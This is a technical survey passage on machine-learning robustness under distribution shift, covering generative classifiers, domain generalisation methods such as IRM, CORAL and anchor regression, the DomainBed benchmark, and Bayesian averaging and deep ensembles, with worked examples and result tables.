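With unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes, because both produce linear rules and logistic regression approaches the best one. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice when two inputs are closely related, and more data do not correct this. The independence assumption adds bias but reduces variance, much as a penalty does. Ng and Jordan expected naive Bayes to do better on small samples and logistic regression to overtake it on larger ones, and their experiments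 on 15 datasets broadly supported this. In *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, Xue and Titterington (2008) questioned whether this pattern is reliable, based on their own experiments.

### Generative classifiers under shift

Ng and Jordan's result is about sample size, not distribution shift. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested modern generative classifiers on five datasets with distribution shifts. For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify an image, they added noise to it, used the model to remove the noise under each possible label, and chose the label that gave the lowest error. For text, they trained a language model on comments with the label at the start of each, and chose the label that made the comment most probable.

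All settings were chosen by accuracy on source data, without using group labels. The table compares the generative classifier with plain training and with the best of four discriminative methods, one of which balances the classes. The target column gives worst-group accuracy for the first three datasets, accuracy at a new hospital for Camelyon17, and worst-region accuracy in later years for the FMoW satellite images.

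| Dataset | Source, plain | Source, generative | Target, plain | Target, best discriminative | Target, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |

The generative classifier had the highest target accuracy on all five datasets, but its advantage varied greatly. On CelebA it beat the class-balanced method by half a point. On CivilComments it beat the best discriminative method by 3.3 points, but its source accuracy was 10.8 points lower than that of plain training.

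Li and colleagues trained every classifier from scratch to make the comparison fair, which explains why plain training reached only 32.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for the pretrained network of Kirichenko and colleagues. But the diffusion model used images compressed by a network trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced this network with a simple compression fitted to Waterbirds alone, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still far above 32.9%, but the pretrained component seems to have accounted for over a third of the diffusion model's advantage. On Camelyon17, the simple compression did better, at 93.8%.

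On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers also lay on the same line relating source to target accuracy as the discriminative networks, so their gains were roughly what would be expected from their higher source accuracy. On CelebA and CivilComments, they were above the line, which is evidence of effective robustness even though the gains in the table are small.

### Why modelling the input can help

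Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of generative classifiers to their continuing to learn from majority examples after they have learned the spurious cue. A discriminative network that has learned the cue soon predicts most majority examples correctly and confidently, so their loss is close to zero and they contribute little to further learning. In the CivilComments experiments, the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished in the discriminative network, but in the generative network it stayed about as large as the gradient from minority examples, because there was always more of the text to model.

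They also tested whether learning the structure of the text in general would be enough. They moved the label to the end of each comment, so that the same network learned to predict the text without the label and then the label from the text. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% when the network learned only to predict the label and 61.4% when it modelled the text given the label. The benefit therefore came from modelling inputs separately for each class, not from language modelling in general. Larger discriminative image networks did not help either, so the diffusion model's greater size is unlikely to explain its advantage.

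A generative classifier can still use a spurious cue. An example is linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian cloud. If the inputs are uncorrelated within each class, the weight of an input is

(difference between its class means) / (its variance within a class).

Suppose one input is genuinely related to the label: it is centred on +1 or −1, depending on the label, with a standard deviation of 0.15. A spurious cue is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The genuine input gets a weight of 2/0.0225 = 89 and the cue gets 1.6/0.36 = 4.4, so the cue hardly affects predictions, even when it disagrees with the label.

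If the standard deviation of the genuine input is 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6 while the cue's stays at 4.4. Accuracy on examples where the cue misleads is then 63%, although the genuine input alone would give 95%. In the source, the cue raises overall accuracy from about 95% to 96%. The method gives more weight to inputs that predict the label consistently, so it is protected from spurious inputs only if the genuine ones are more consistent.

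Li and colleagues found the same dependence in simulations with about a thousand additional noise inputs. When the standard deviation was 0.15, discriminant analysis gave almost no weight to the cue after as few as 16 examples, while unpenalised logistic regression needed thousands to stop relying on it. When the standard deviation was 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both the source and target domains.

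### Costs and other kinds of robustness

Diffusion classifiers need a lot of computation to make a prediction, an amount Li and colleagues call impractically high at present. For each image in Waterbirds, CelebA and Camelyon17, they ran the network 200 times, with 100 noise samples for each of two labels. Text classifiers need less computation because they need only one run for each possible label.

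In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) looked for Ng and Jordan's two regimes in transformers trained from scratch on nine text datasets, using between 128 examples and the full data. With 12 layers, the generative networks did better than the discriminative one on small samples, but their advantage shrank as the data grew. With a single layer, all the networks performed close to chance on small samples, and only the discriminative one improved much with more data.

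Kasa and colleagues did not test distribution shift, but they randomly deleted words or word fragments from the test texts. The 12-layer discriminative network lost 10% of its score when 51% of the words or fragments were deleted. The language model that predicted text from left to right, the type that Li and colleagues used, reached the same loss at 38%, and a text diffusion model reached it at 54%. The discriminative network was also well calibrated at every sample size on SST-5, a set of film reviews with five ratings. A developer who needs reliable probabilities from a small sample may therefore prefer it even where a generative network classifies more accurately.

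## Classifying data from domains never seen in training

Group-robust training requires training data from every group the classifier will be used on. But a hospital that adopts a risk model often contributed no data to it, and nobody can list in advance how its patients and practices differ. Domain generalisation is the problem of training a classifier for such a target using labelled data from several other sources, known as domains or environments, and no data from the target itself. In domain adaptation, a related problem, the developer has at least unlabelled target data. Researchers evaluate domain generalisation by training on all the domains but one and testing on the one left out, repeating this until every domain has served as the target.

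Comparing data from several sources can show which patterns differ between them and which do not. Most methods penalise some kind of difference between the sources, because whatever is constant across them may also hold in the target. The methods differ in what they try to keep constant.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. It looks for features that call for the same last layer in every source. Let Φ be the part of the network that computes the features, w the last layer, and R_e the average loss in source e, where there are E sources. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives the objective as

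minimise (1/E) Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to: w is the best last layer for Φ in every source e.

Without the constraint, this is plain training (ERM) with equal weight for each source. The constraint is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each source. The usual practical version lets Φ output the score itself, multiplies the score by a number s, and penalises the slope of the loss at s = 1:

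(1/E) Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(s·Φ)/ds at s = 1)²].

If rescaling the scores would lower the loss in some source, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive.

Suppose a classifier must tell apart two kinds of digit written in coloured ink. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both sources, because some labels are wrong. Its colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. If the labels and both cues are coded as +1 or −1, the score that minimises squared error for a cue that agrees with probability p is (2p − 1) times the cue. The multiplier for shape is 0.5 in both sources, but the multiplier for colour is 0.8 in one and 0.6 in the other, so no single colour multiplier is best in both.

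ERM selects the colour rule, which has an average loss of 0.51 with a multiplier of 0.7, compared with 0.75 for the shape rule. The slopes for the colour rule are −0.14 and +0.14, which gives a penalty of 0.0196 before multiplying by λ. The shape rule has no penalty. The objective is therefore lower for the shape rule than for the colour rule only if λ is above 0.24/0.0196, or about 12, where 0.24 is the difference in average loss. If the colours in the target agree with the label only 10% of the time, the colour rule is right for 10% of digits and the shape rule for 75%. The penalty can thus make the classifier much more accurate on the target, but only if λ is large enough to raise the loss on the source data.

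### CORAL

CORAL, which Baochen Sun and Kate Saenko published in 2016, compares the features themselves. Let μ_e be the mean of the features in source e and C_e their covariance matrix. CORAL adds to the average loss

λ Σ_{e<f} (‖μ_e − μ_f‖² + ‖C_e − C_f‖²),

where the sum runs over all pairs of sources and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty reduces differences such as brighter images or noisier sensors.

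The CORAL penalty does not use labels, which limits what it can detect. If both kinds of digit are equally common, colour has mean 0 and variance 1 in both sources of the example, so a network that used only colour would have a penalty of zero.

The penalty can also damage good features. Suppose 10% of patients are ill in one hospital and 50% in another, and a feature is +1 for every ill patient and −1 for every well one. Its means are −0.8 and 0, and its variances are 0.36 and 1. The squared differences are 0.64 and 0.41, so the penalty is 1.05λ. The feature separates ill patients from well ones perfectly in both hospitals, but training can lower the penalty by distorting the feature.

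### Anchor regression

Anchor regression penalises differences in average error between domains. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, explain the idea with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Their effect on blood pressure should be the same in every hospital. But doctors give them to very ill patients, so their use is also associated with a higher risk of death, and this association varies with each hospital's treatment policy.

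Let r_i be the residual of patient i, which is the outcome minus the prediction, and n_e the number of patients in source e. With the sources as anchors, the method minimises

Σ_e [Σ_{i in e} r_i² + (γ − 1) · (1/n_e) · (Σ_{i in e} r_i)²].

The sum of squared residuals in a source equals their scatter around the source's mean residual r̄_e, plus n_e · r̄_e². The objective is therefore the same as

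Σ_e [Σ_{i in e} (r_i − r̄_e)² + γ · n_e · r̄_e²].

At γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalises predictions that are systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another.

Suppose one model has a residual variance of 1 within each of two equally large hospitals and mean residuals of +0.3 and −0.3, while a second has a variance of 1.2 and mean residuals of zero. The anchor regression objective per patient is 1 + 0.09γ for the first model and 1.2 for the second. Least squares, which corresponds to γ = 1, selects the first model because its objective is only 1.09. With γ = 4, that objective rises to 1.36, so anchor regression selects the second model. The first model would also have an error of 1.36 in a new hospital where its mean residual was twice as large, at 0.6. If the linear model behind the method holds, anchor regression minimises the worst error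 over shifts in the same directions as those between the sources, but larger, up to a limit set by γ.

### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for domain generalisation, many of them with better results than ERM. They had used different networks, datasets and tuning, however, and some had not explained how they chose their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed that puts all methods through the same procedure. The original version had nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM, CORAL and group DRO with whole domains as the groups. It had seven image datasets:

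- Colored MNIST: handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label differently in each domain, as in the example above.
- Rotated MNIST: handwritten digits at six different angles.
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet: objects in different styles, such as photographs, paintings and clip art.
- VLCS: photographs from four older collections.
- Terra Incognita: animals photographed by automatic cameras at different locations.

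For each algorithm and target, they drew 20 random settings of hyperparameters such as the learning rate and penalty strength. They then selected one of the 20 resulting models by each of three methods.

- Source validation: hold back 20% of the data from each source and choose the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-back data.
- Leave-one-source-out: for each setting, train with one source missing, measure accuracy on that source, and repeat for every source. Choose the setting with the highest average and retrain on all sources.
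- Oracle: choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the target. This is not a legitimate method, because it uses the data that the developer is supposed not to have, but it indicates how much a better choice could achieve.

They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, for a total of 45,900 networks. The table shows accuracy on the unseen domain, averaged over the seven datasets.

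| Selection | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Best of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave-one-source-out | 63.8 | 63.9 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 69.4 |

No algorithm beat ERM by as much as one point on average under any of the three selection rules. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison, such as 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They attribute this to a larger pretrained network, random changes to the training images, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. All of these also help on source data. Earlier papers had therefore often compared new methods with a weak version of ERM, though a penalty might still help on a dataset suited to it.

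### Choosing a model without target data

A penalty made a large difference only on Colored MNIST, and that difference depended entirely on the selection rule. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. With source validation, all nine algorithms scored between 51.5% and 52.0%.

The example with two cues explains why. On pooled source data, the colour rule is right 85% of the time and the shape rule 75%, so selecting by source accuracy will discard the models in which the penalty has worked. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% with oracle selection and ERM 70.7%, so IRM's small lead in the last row of the table comes from Colored MNIST alone.

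In DomainBed, leave-one-source-out validation gave lower average accuracy than source validation for every algorithm, although it seems closer to the real problem because it tests each setting on a domain the model has not seen. For ERM, about four-fifths of the drop came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. With only two sources, each trial model trains on one, and a single source cannot show which cue is unstable. The method also assumes that the target differs from the sources in the same way the sources differ from each other.

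Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing the settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the weights. Every rule for choosing the settings depends on an assumption about how the source domains relate to the target, and that assumption cannot be confirmed from source data.

### A bottleneck penalty on re-running

Later methods still reported large gains. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) adds a penalty on the entropy of the features, a relative of the variational bottleneck used for language models. The penalty addresses a gap in IRM. If a digit's shape determined its label perfectly, a network that used both shape and colour could have almost no loss in any source, so IRM's constraint would not remove the colour. An entropy penalty would, because the colour adds information to the features without improving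 the predictions. In small constructed examples, the bottleneck helped when the stable features fully determined the label, and IRM helped when they determined it only partly.

The published accuracy of ERM with this penalty on Terra Incognita was 56.4%. Chen and Seghouane (2026), in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, reran it alongside other methods under a common procedure. The table shows their results with a ResNet-50, and the last column averages Terra Incognita, PACS, VLCS and Office-Home.

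| Method | Terra Incognita, published | Terra Incognita, re-run | Four datasets, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.1 | 49.0 | 68.7 |
| ERM with bottleneck | 56.4 | 50.3 | 68.3 |
| IRM with bottleneck | 54.1 | 42.8 | 64.8 |
| CORAL | 47.6 | 41.6 | 66.9 |
| RDM (matches the losses across sources) | 47.5 | 49.5 | 69.4 |

An apparent ten-point lead over ERM shrank to 1.3 points (standard errors 0.7 and 0.8), and the bottleneck did slightly worse than ERM over four datasets. RDM, in contrast, improved on Terra Incognita and stayed ahead of ERM on average.

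A different selection rule could account for most of the drop from 56.4% to 50.3%, so the drop alone does not show that the original experiment was wrong. In DomainBed, oracle selection raised ERM's accuracy on Terra Incognita by 5.5 points, from 47.2% to 52.7%, without changing the objective. Chen and Seghouane were also testing their own method against these baselines, and they describe no separate tuning for each baseline, which may have hurt methods that are sensitive to λ. Their re-run figures for another method, ARM, match the published ones exactly on two datasets, including the standard errors, so at least those rows are probably not new results. The re-run is better evidence that the published lead is fragile than that the penalty has no effect.

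### Recognising activities from phone sensors

DomainBed contains only images. The largest later test uses smartphone motion sensors to distinguish activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran 410,400 experiments with 13 training objectives, four network designs, five ways to initialise the weights and four versions of each design (the original and three modifications). In the cross-dataset test, the target was a different collection of recordings. In the cross-position test, the people and phones were the same, but the phone was on a different part of the body, such as the shin instead of the waist.

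When only the objective was changed, none of the 12 alternatives was significantly better than ERM in either test, and several were significantly worse across datasets. Over all settings tried, CORAL beat ERM in 33% of cross-dataset runs and was 2.0 points worse on average. VREx, which penalises differences in loss between the sources, was 7.0 points worse. Across positions, CORAL was level with ERM and VREx was 1.0 point worse. IRM was not tested.

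The most competitive alternative, ERM++, does not penalise differences between sources. It trains the last layer before the rest and averages the network's weights, much like the methods that worked for pretrained image networks. Alone, it gained 0.8 points across datasets, which was not significant. Combined with a modification that adapts the network's filters to each input, it gained 2.9 points across datasets. With both this modification and pretraining on unlabelled source recordings, it gained 4.9 points across positions, reaching 52.5%.

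These combined gains are probably overstated. Napoli and Borin used only source data to choose each combination's settings and stopping point, but they ranked the 260 combinations by accuracy on the targets. A developer would have to choose a combination without that ranking, and the best result among so many is partly due to luck.

They also measured how much the choice of stopping point affects target accuracy. They saved each network every 100 steps over 10,000 training steps, then compared the version with the highest source accuracy with the version that did best on the target. The table shows the average gain over plain ERM, in percentage points, for the ten leading combinations that changed the objective, the initialisation and the design together.

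| Test | Chosen on source data | Best on the target | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-dataset | 2.31 | 4.31 | 53% |
| Cross-position | 2.00 | 7.61 | 26% |

Both columns come from the same training runs, so closing the gap does not require a better objective. However, nobody knows whether any rule for choosing a version using source data could close it. The version that scores best on the target out of 100 is also there partly by luck, which makes the available gain look somewhat larger than it is.

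### Video, sound and vibration

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly tested methods that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, selected models by source validation, and concluded that the specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM. One of the methods does better in their tables than this conclusion suggests.

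MOOSA gives the network extra tasks during training, such as predicting sound features from video features. MBCD sometimes leaves out one kind of input during training and uses an averaged copy of the network as a teacher. The table shows average accuracy on unseen domains, with the last column showing a network trained on the target domain itself.

| Task | ERM | MOOSA | MBCD | Trained on target |
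|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, new kitchen (video, sound) | 59.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoons (video, sound) | 68.9 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults, new operating conditions (vibration, sound) | 69.9 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment, new dataset (video, sound, text) | 65.6 | 66.6 | 62.3 | 75.2 |

A gain of eight points on motor faults is sizeable, and MOOSA also had higher average accuracy than ERM for every other combination of inputs that Dong and colleagues tried with several sources. But the gains vary from one to eight points, and MBCD, the best method for kitchen actions with video and sound, was the worst on motor faults. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

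Training on more source domains helped at least as much as using a better method. On the kitchen videos, ERM's average accuracy rose 8.5 points, from 51.3% with one training kitchen to 59.8% with two. The best specialised method added another 5.1 points. Part of the gain from a second kitchen may simply come from having more data.

Pretraining made an even larger difference where it suited the task. On the actions by humans, animals and cartoons, the largest of three CLIP models reached 91.1% without training on the source domains, 20 points above the best specialised method. On the kitchen actions, which require finer distinctions, the best pretrained model without further training reached 39.7%, far below ERM.

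### Anchor regression in intensive care

Intensive care is a less promising setting for domain generalisation than most, because earlier studies there had found little benefit from it. Londschien and colleagues collected the records of about 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. They trained on six core databases, leaving out whichever one was the target. They used the other three only as targets, because these differed most in their patients or in what staff recorded. One comes from a children's hospital in China.

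The study tested linear anchor regression and a version for boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With trees, the anchor penalty lowered the mean squared error by around 1% in four of the nine databases and by around 3% in the children's hospital. With linear models, it lowered the error by 1% to 3% in three databases, including the children's hospital. For predicting acute kidney injury, a measure of how well the model detects rare events improved by about 4% in the children's hospital and about 1% in some of the others. Other databases showed no clear benefit.

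The pattern agrees with the theory, under which the penalty should protect against shifts larger than those between the sources but need not improve average performance. The theory also assumes that the anchor influences the patient's condition from outside, as the hospital does. Diagnosis codes assigned at the end of the stay violate this assumption, but using them as anchors still improved some predictions.

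The main difficulty is choosing γ. Londschien and colleagues read these gains from curves of each target's error against γ, so the gains show what a good choice could achieve. When they chose γ by leaving out one source hospital at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three most different ones, where the penalty could have helped most. In the linear models, the best γ also depended on the ordinary penalty on the coefficients. When that penalty was ten times stronger, the best γ was about ten times smaller, so a developer cannot set γ from a guess about the size of the shift alone.

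### What the method is worth in local patients

To show how much a small reduction in error matters, Londschien and colleagues converted it into a number of patients from the target hospital. They trained models from scratch on 25, 35, 50 and more of these patients, drawing 20 random samples of each size and taking the median error. They then looked up how many local patients a model needed to match the one trained elsewhere. If doubling the number of local patients would lower the error by only 1%, a method that lowers it by 1% is as useful as doubling the local sample.

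With the best γ, the anchor penalty roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the imported model for one Boston database with boosted trees and for three databases with linear models. These three included the large American database, where the raw gain had looked minor. By this measure, the gain in the children's hospital was relatively small, although its error had fallen most, because fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the imported model there with or without the penalty.

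For five of the six core databases, the data from the other hospitals were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, depending on the task. The outside data added nothing once a hospital had somewhere between 10,000 and 50,000 patients of its own.

Between these extremes, the best approach was to adapt the imported model to the local patients. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues minimise

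Σ_i (y_i − x_i·β)² + α ‖β − β_source‖²

over the local patients, where β_source are the coefficients from the other hospitals. This penalty works like the one that keeps a fine-tuned network near its pretrained weights. The local patients also make it possible to choose α and γ by cross-validation on the target, which removes the main obstacle to tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had raised a similar point about their own benchmarks: someone who wants to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a few cartoons.

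## Bayesian averaging and ensembles of networks

Methods for unseen domains look for one rule that holds everywhere, but the source data are often not enough to identify it. Bayesian model averaging instead averages the predictions of many rules that fit the training data. If their predictions differ for an unfamiliar input, the averaged probability is less extreme, so the classifier should at least be less confident where it has little evidence. Some approximate Bayesian networks do cope well with distribution shift, as many researchers expected for this reason, but a more exact version of the calculation can be less accurate under shift than ordinary training.

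### From a formula to a procedure

A MAP estimate uses only the most probable setting of the network's weights, while the full Bayesian prediction averages over all of them. In practice, a developer approximates that average with S settings, w₁ to w_S, drawn from the posterior:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ).

The developer runs the input through the network once with each setting and averages the predicted probabilities.

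The hard part is drawing from the posterior of a large network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest. It moves the weights around like a particle on a landscape, so that they spend more time in regions of higher posterior probability. This is slow even for small networks, so most developers use cheaper approximations:

- Last-layer Laplace trains the network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a Gaussian around that layer's weights. The more sharply the loss rises around the solution, the narrower the Gaussian.
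- Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own independent Gaussian and learns all the means and variances. The objective is the average log loss plus a KL term that measures the distance from the prior, as in Bayesian-LoRA.
- Variational gradient descent (VGD) fixes one variance for all weights and learns only the means.
- SWAG continues training from a finished network, saves the weights at intervals, and fits a Gaussian to the saved settings. A simpler version, SWA, uses only their mean, which gives a single network.
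- Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each training step and keeps some of the later settings as draws.
- A deep ensemble consists of several networks, typically five to ten, trained from different random starts. Its prediction is the average of theirs.

All of these methods except the deep ensemble explore one basin, a region of low loss around a single solution. A deep ensemble covers several basins but uses only one point in each. MultiSWA and MultiSWAG combine the two approaches by applying SWA or SWAG to every ensemble member.

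Researchers disagree about whether a plain ensemble counts as Bayesian, because building one doesn't require computing a posterior. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that such an ensemble is equivalent to Bayesian averaging with a very flexible prior learned from the data.

### A pixel that is always black

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) seeks to explain why averaging with HMC can, surprisingly, be much less accurate than a MAP estimate of the same network when images are corrupted. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, HMC was over 5 points more accurate than MAP, but on heavily pixelated versions its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for MAP.

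Their explanation starts with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which some pixels near the border are black, with value 0, in every training image. The first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight w. For a pixel that is always 0 the product is 0 whatever w is, so the probability of the training data does not depend on w. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for this weight is

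p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w) ∝ p(w).

The training data contain no information about w, so HMC samples it from the prior. In the MAP objective, only the L2 penalty depends on w, so MAP sets it to zero.

The difference has no effect until the pixel lights up. Suppose 100 pixels are always black in training, the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, and the test images contain noise with a standard deviation of 3. In a network drawn from the posterior, these pixels add a random amount to each hidden unit's input, with standard deviation

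√(100 × 0.1² × 3²) = 3.

In the MAP network they add nothing.

In linear regression, the random amounts cancel when the predictions are averaged, and the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. But most networks use units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If such a unit receives only this noise, its output averages 1.2, because no negative outputs offset the positive ones. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a pixel that becomes bright enough determines the class a sampled network predicts, whatever digit the image shows.

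The L2 penalty protects the MAP network. Without it, the weights of the black pixels would keep their random initial values throughout training.

The same problem arises for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. If two sensors always give the same reading, the data determine only the sum of their weights. The posterior for the difference between the weights then equals the prior, and predictions become erratic when one sensor drifts. Convolutional networks apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, so for them the problem arises in directions in which the patches do not vary.

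### How much accuracy exact inference lost

The table shows the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers that Izmailov and colleagues trained on clean MNIST digits.

| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Changed brightness | 50.6 | 68.9 | 22.3 |
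| Added stripe | 34.1 | 47.7 | 34.8 |
| Outlines only | 68.0 | 70.0 | 63.3 |

Noise and brightness changes, which alter pixels that were constant in training, hurt HMC most. A more direct test supports the explanation. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, HMC lost accuracy and MAP was hardly affected. When they added it along the 50 directions of greatest variation, both methods lost about the same amount of accuracy.

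The mean-field method is less exact than HMC but more robust to noise. In the example of the two sensors, it must give each weight an independent Gaussian. The data fix the sum of the weights closely, so both Gaussians must be narrow, which also keeps the difference from varying much. However, a pixel that is always black has its own weight, and that weight can keep the prior's full spread, which may be why the method still did worse than MAP on noisy digits.

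Exact inference with HMC was less accurate than MAP under some shifts and more accurate under others. A convolutional network trained on MNIST was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate with HMC than with MAP on photographs of house numbers. But a network trained on CIFAR-10 was more accurate with HMC on photographs from another collection. HMC also did better when ten pixels revealed the label in training but not in the test, where a convolutional network reached 64.3% accuracy with HMC and 48.6% with MAP. Deep ensembles were more accurate than HMC in all three comparisons.

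### A prior that follows the inputs

Izmailov and colleagues' remedy is to make the prior narrow where the inputs do not vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights into each first-layer unit get the prior

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI),

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along a principal direction with variance s_j, the prior variance is α·s_j + ε. A direction that never varies in training gets only ε, so its weights stay close to zero in every draw.

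Like principal component regression, this prior relies on the assumption that directions with little variation in the source carry little signal in the target.

The new prior made HMC much more accurate for the two-layer network on MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, bringing it close to the accuracy of deep ensembles. The prior helped much less for a convolutional network on MNIST, and HMC still did worse than MAP on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. When ten pixels revealed the label, the two-layer network's accuracy was 90.8% with the ordinary prior but 87.0% with the new one, because those pixels varied a lot in training and the new prior therefore allowed them large weights.

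Another approach uses the undetermined directions as a warning. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, perturbs a trained network's weights only in directions that leave its predictions on the training data unchanged. If these perturbations change the prediction for a new input, the training data did not determine that prediction. Miani reports better calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs than with earlier methods. A spread of weights that makes a noisy digit harder to classify can therefore still help flag it as unusual. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) also begins with an input that is constant in training. Its method increases the uncertainty for inputs far from the training data, and the paper reports gains in accuracy and calibration under covariate shift.

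### Scoring the sleep of mice and rats

The corruptions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 are artificial. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested nine approximations on shifts that occur in real laboratories. The task was to label each four-second window of a rodent's recorded electrical signals as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The training set had 169 24-hour recordings, or about 3.7 million windows, all from ordinary mice. The five target cohorts were mice with narcolepsy, three groups of mice from other laboratories, and a group of rats. Equipment and scoring habits could also differ.

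They used two networks, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. The table shows the log loss and F1 averaged over the three sleep stages. The OOD columns are averages over the five cohorts.

| Method | U-Sleep F1, ID | U-Sleep F1, OOD | U-Sleep log loss, OOD | CNN-GRU F1, OOD | CNN-GRU log loss, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.481 | 77.1 | 0.423 |
| MAP, temperature scaling | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.460 | 77.1 | 0.396 |
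| Last-layer Laplace | 89.7 | 76.0 | 0.481 | 77.1 | 0.423 |
| VGD | 90.6 | 75.2 | 0.473 | 79.2 | 0.356 |
| Mean-field variational | 90.5 | 79.6 | 0.415 | 77.4 | 0.390 |
| SWA | 91.5 | 78.0 | 0.435 | 77.2 | 0.396 |
| SWAG | 91.7 | 79.2 | 0.376 | 78.8 | 0.361 |
| SGLD | 91.7 | 80.6 | 0.362 | 78.7 | 0.375 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.7 | 82.1 | 0.299 | 79.7 | 0.347 |
| MultiSWA | 91.9 | 82.2 | 0.315 | 77.7 | 0.382 |
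| MultiSWAG | 91.9 | 82.5 | 0.311 | 78.9 | 0.352 |

For U-Sleep, the best method raised F1 by 2.2 points on the source and by 6.5 points under shift. If F1 followed a line of slope 1 on the probit scale, the gain on the source would predict an F1 of about 80 under shift. The actual F1 was 82.5, which suggests some effective robustness, although F1 is not the same as accuracy.

SWA, which produces one network, achieved most of the gain on the source (1.8 points) without averaging predictions. Under shift it gained only 2.0 points, while the methods that average the predictions of separately trained U-Sleep networks gained more than 6.

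The differences are less certain than they appear in the table. Single U-Sleep networks varied so much between seeds that MAP's mean OOD score has a 95% interval of 76.0 ± 4.4. Part of the ensemble's gain may come from reducing the effect of a bad seed. VGD's shortfall of 0.8 points is too small to count as harm, since its interval is ±6.2. For CNN-GRU, the ensemble's gain of 2.6 points in F1 is within MAP's interval, although the improvement in log loss is clearer.

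Last-layer Laplace changed no results at the precision reported, probably in part because 3.7 million training windows made the Gaussian around the last layer's weights very narrow. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods also ignore the uncertainty in all earlier layers and so understate the total. Its method adds an estimate of the earlier layers' contribution, and the paper proves that this never lowers the predicted uncertainty.

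Averaging also helped users decide which predictions to trust. With MultiSWAG on U-Sleep, the AUROC for using uncertainty to distinguish shifted recordings from source recordings rose from 0.72 to 0.83. The AUROC for finding windows on which two human scorers disagreed did not improve consistently. These windows may be inherently ambiguous, and adding networks cannot resolve that ambiguity.

### Why both results can be true

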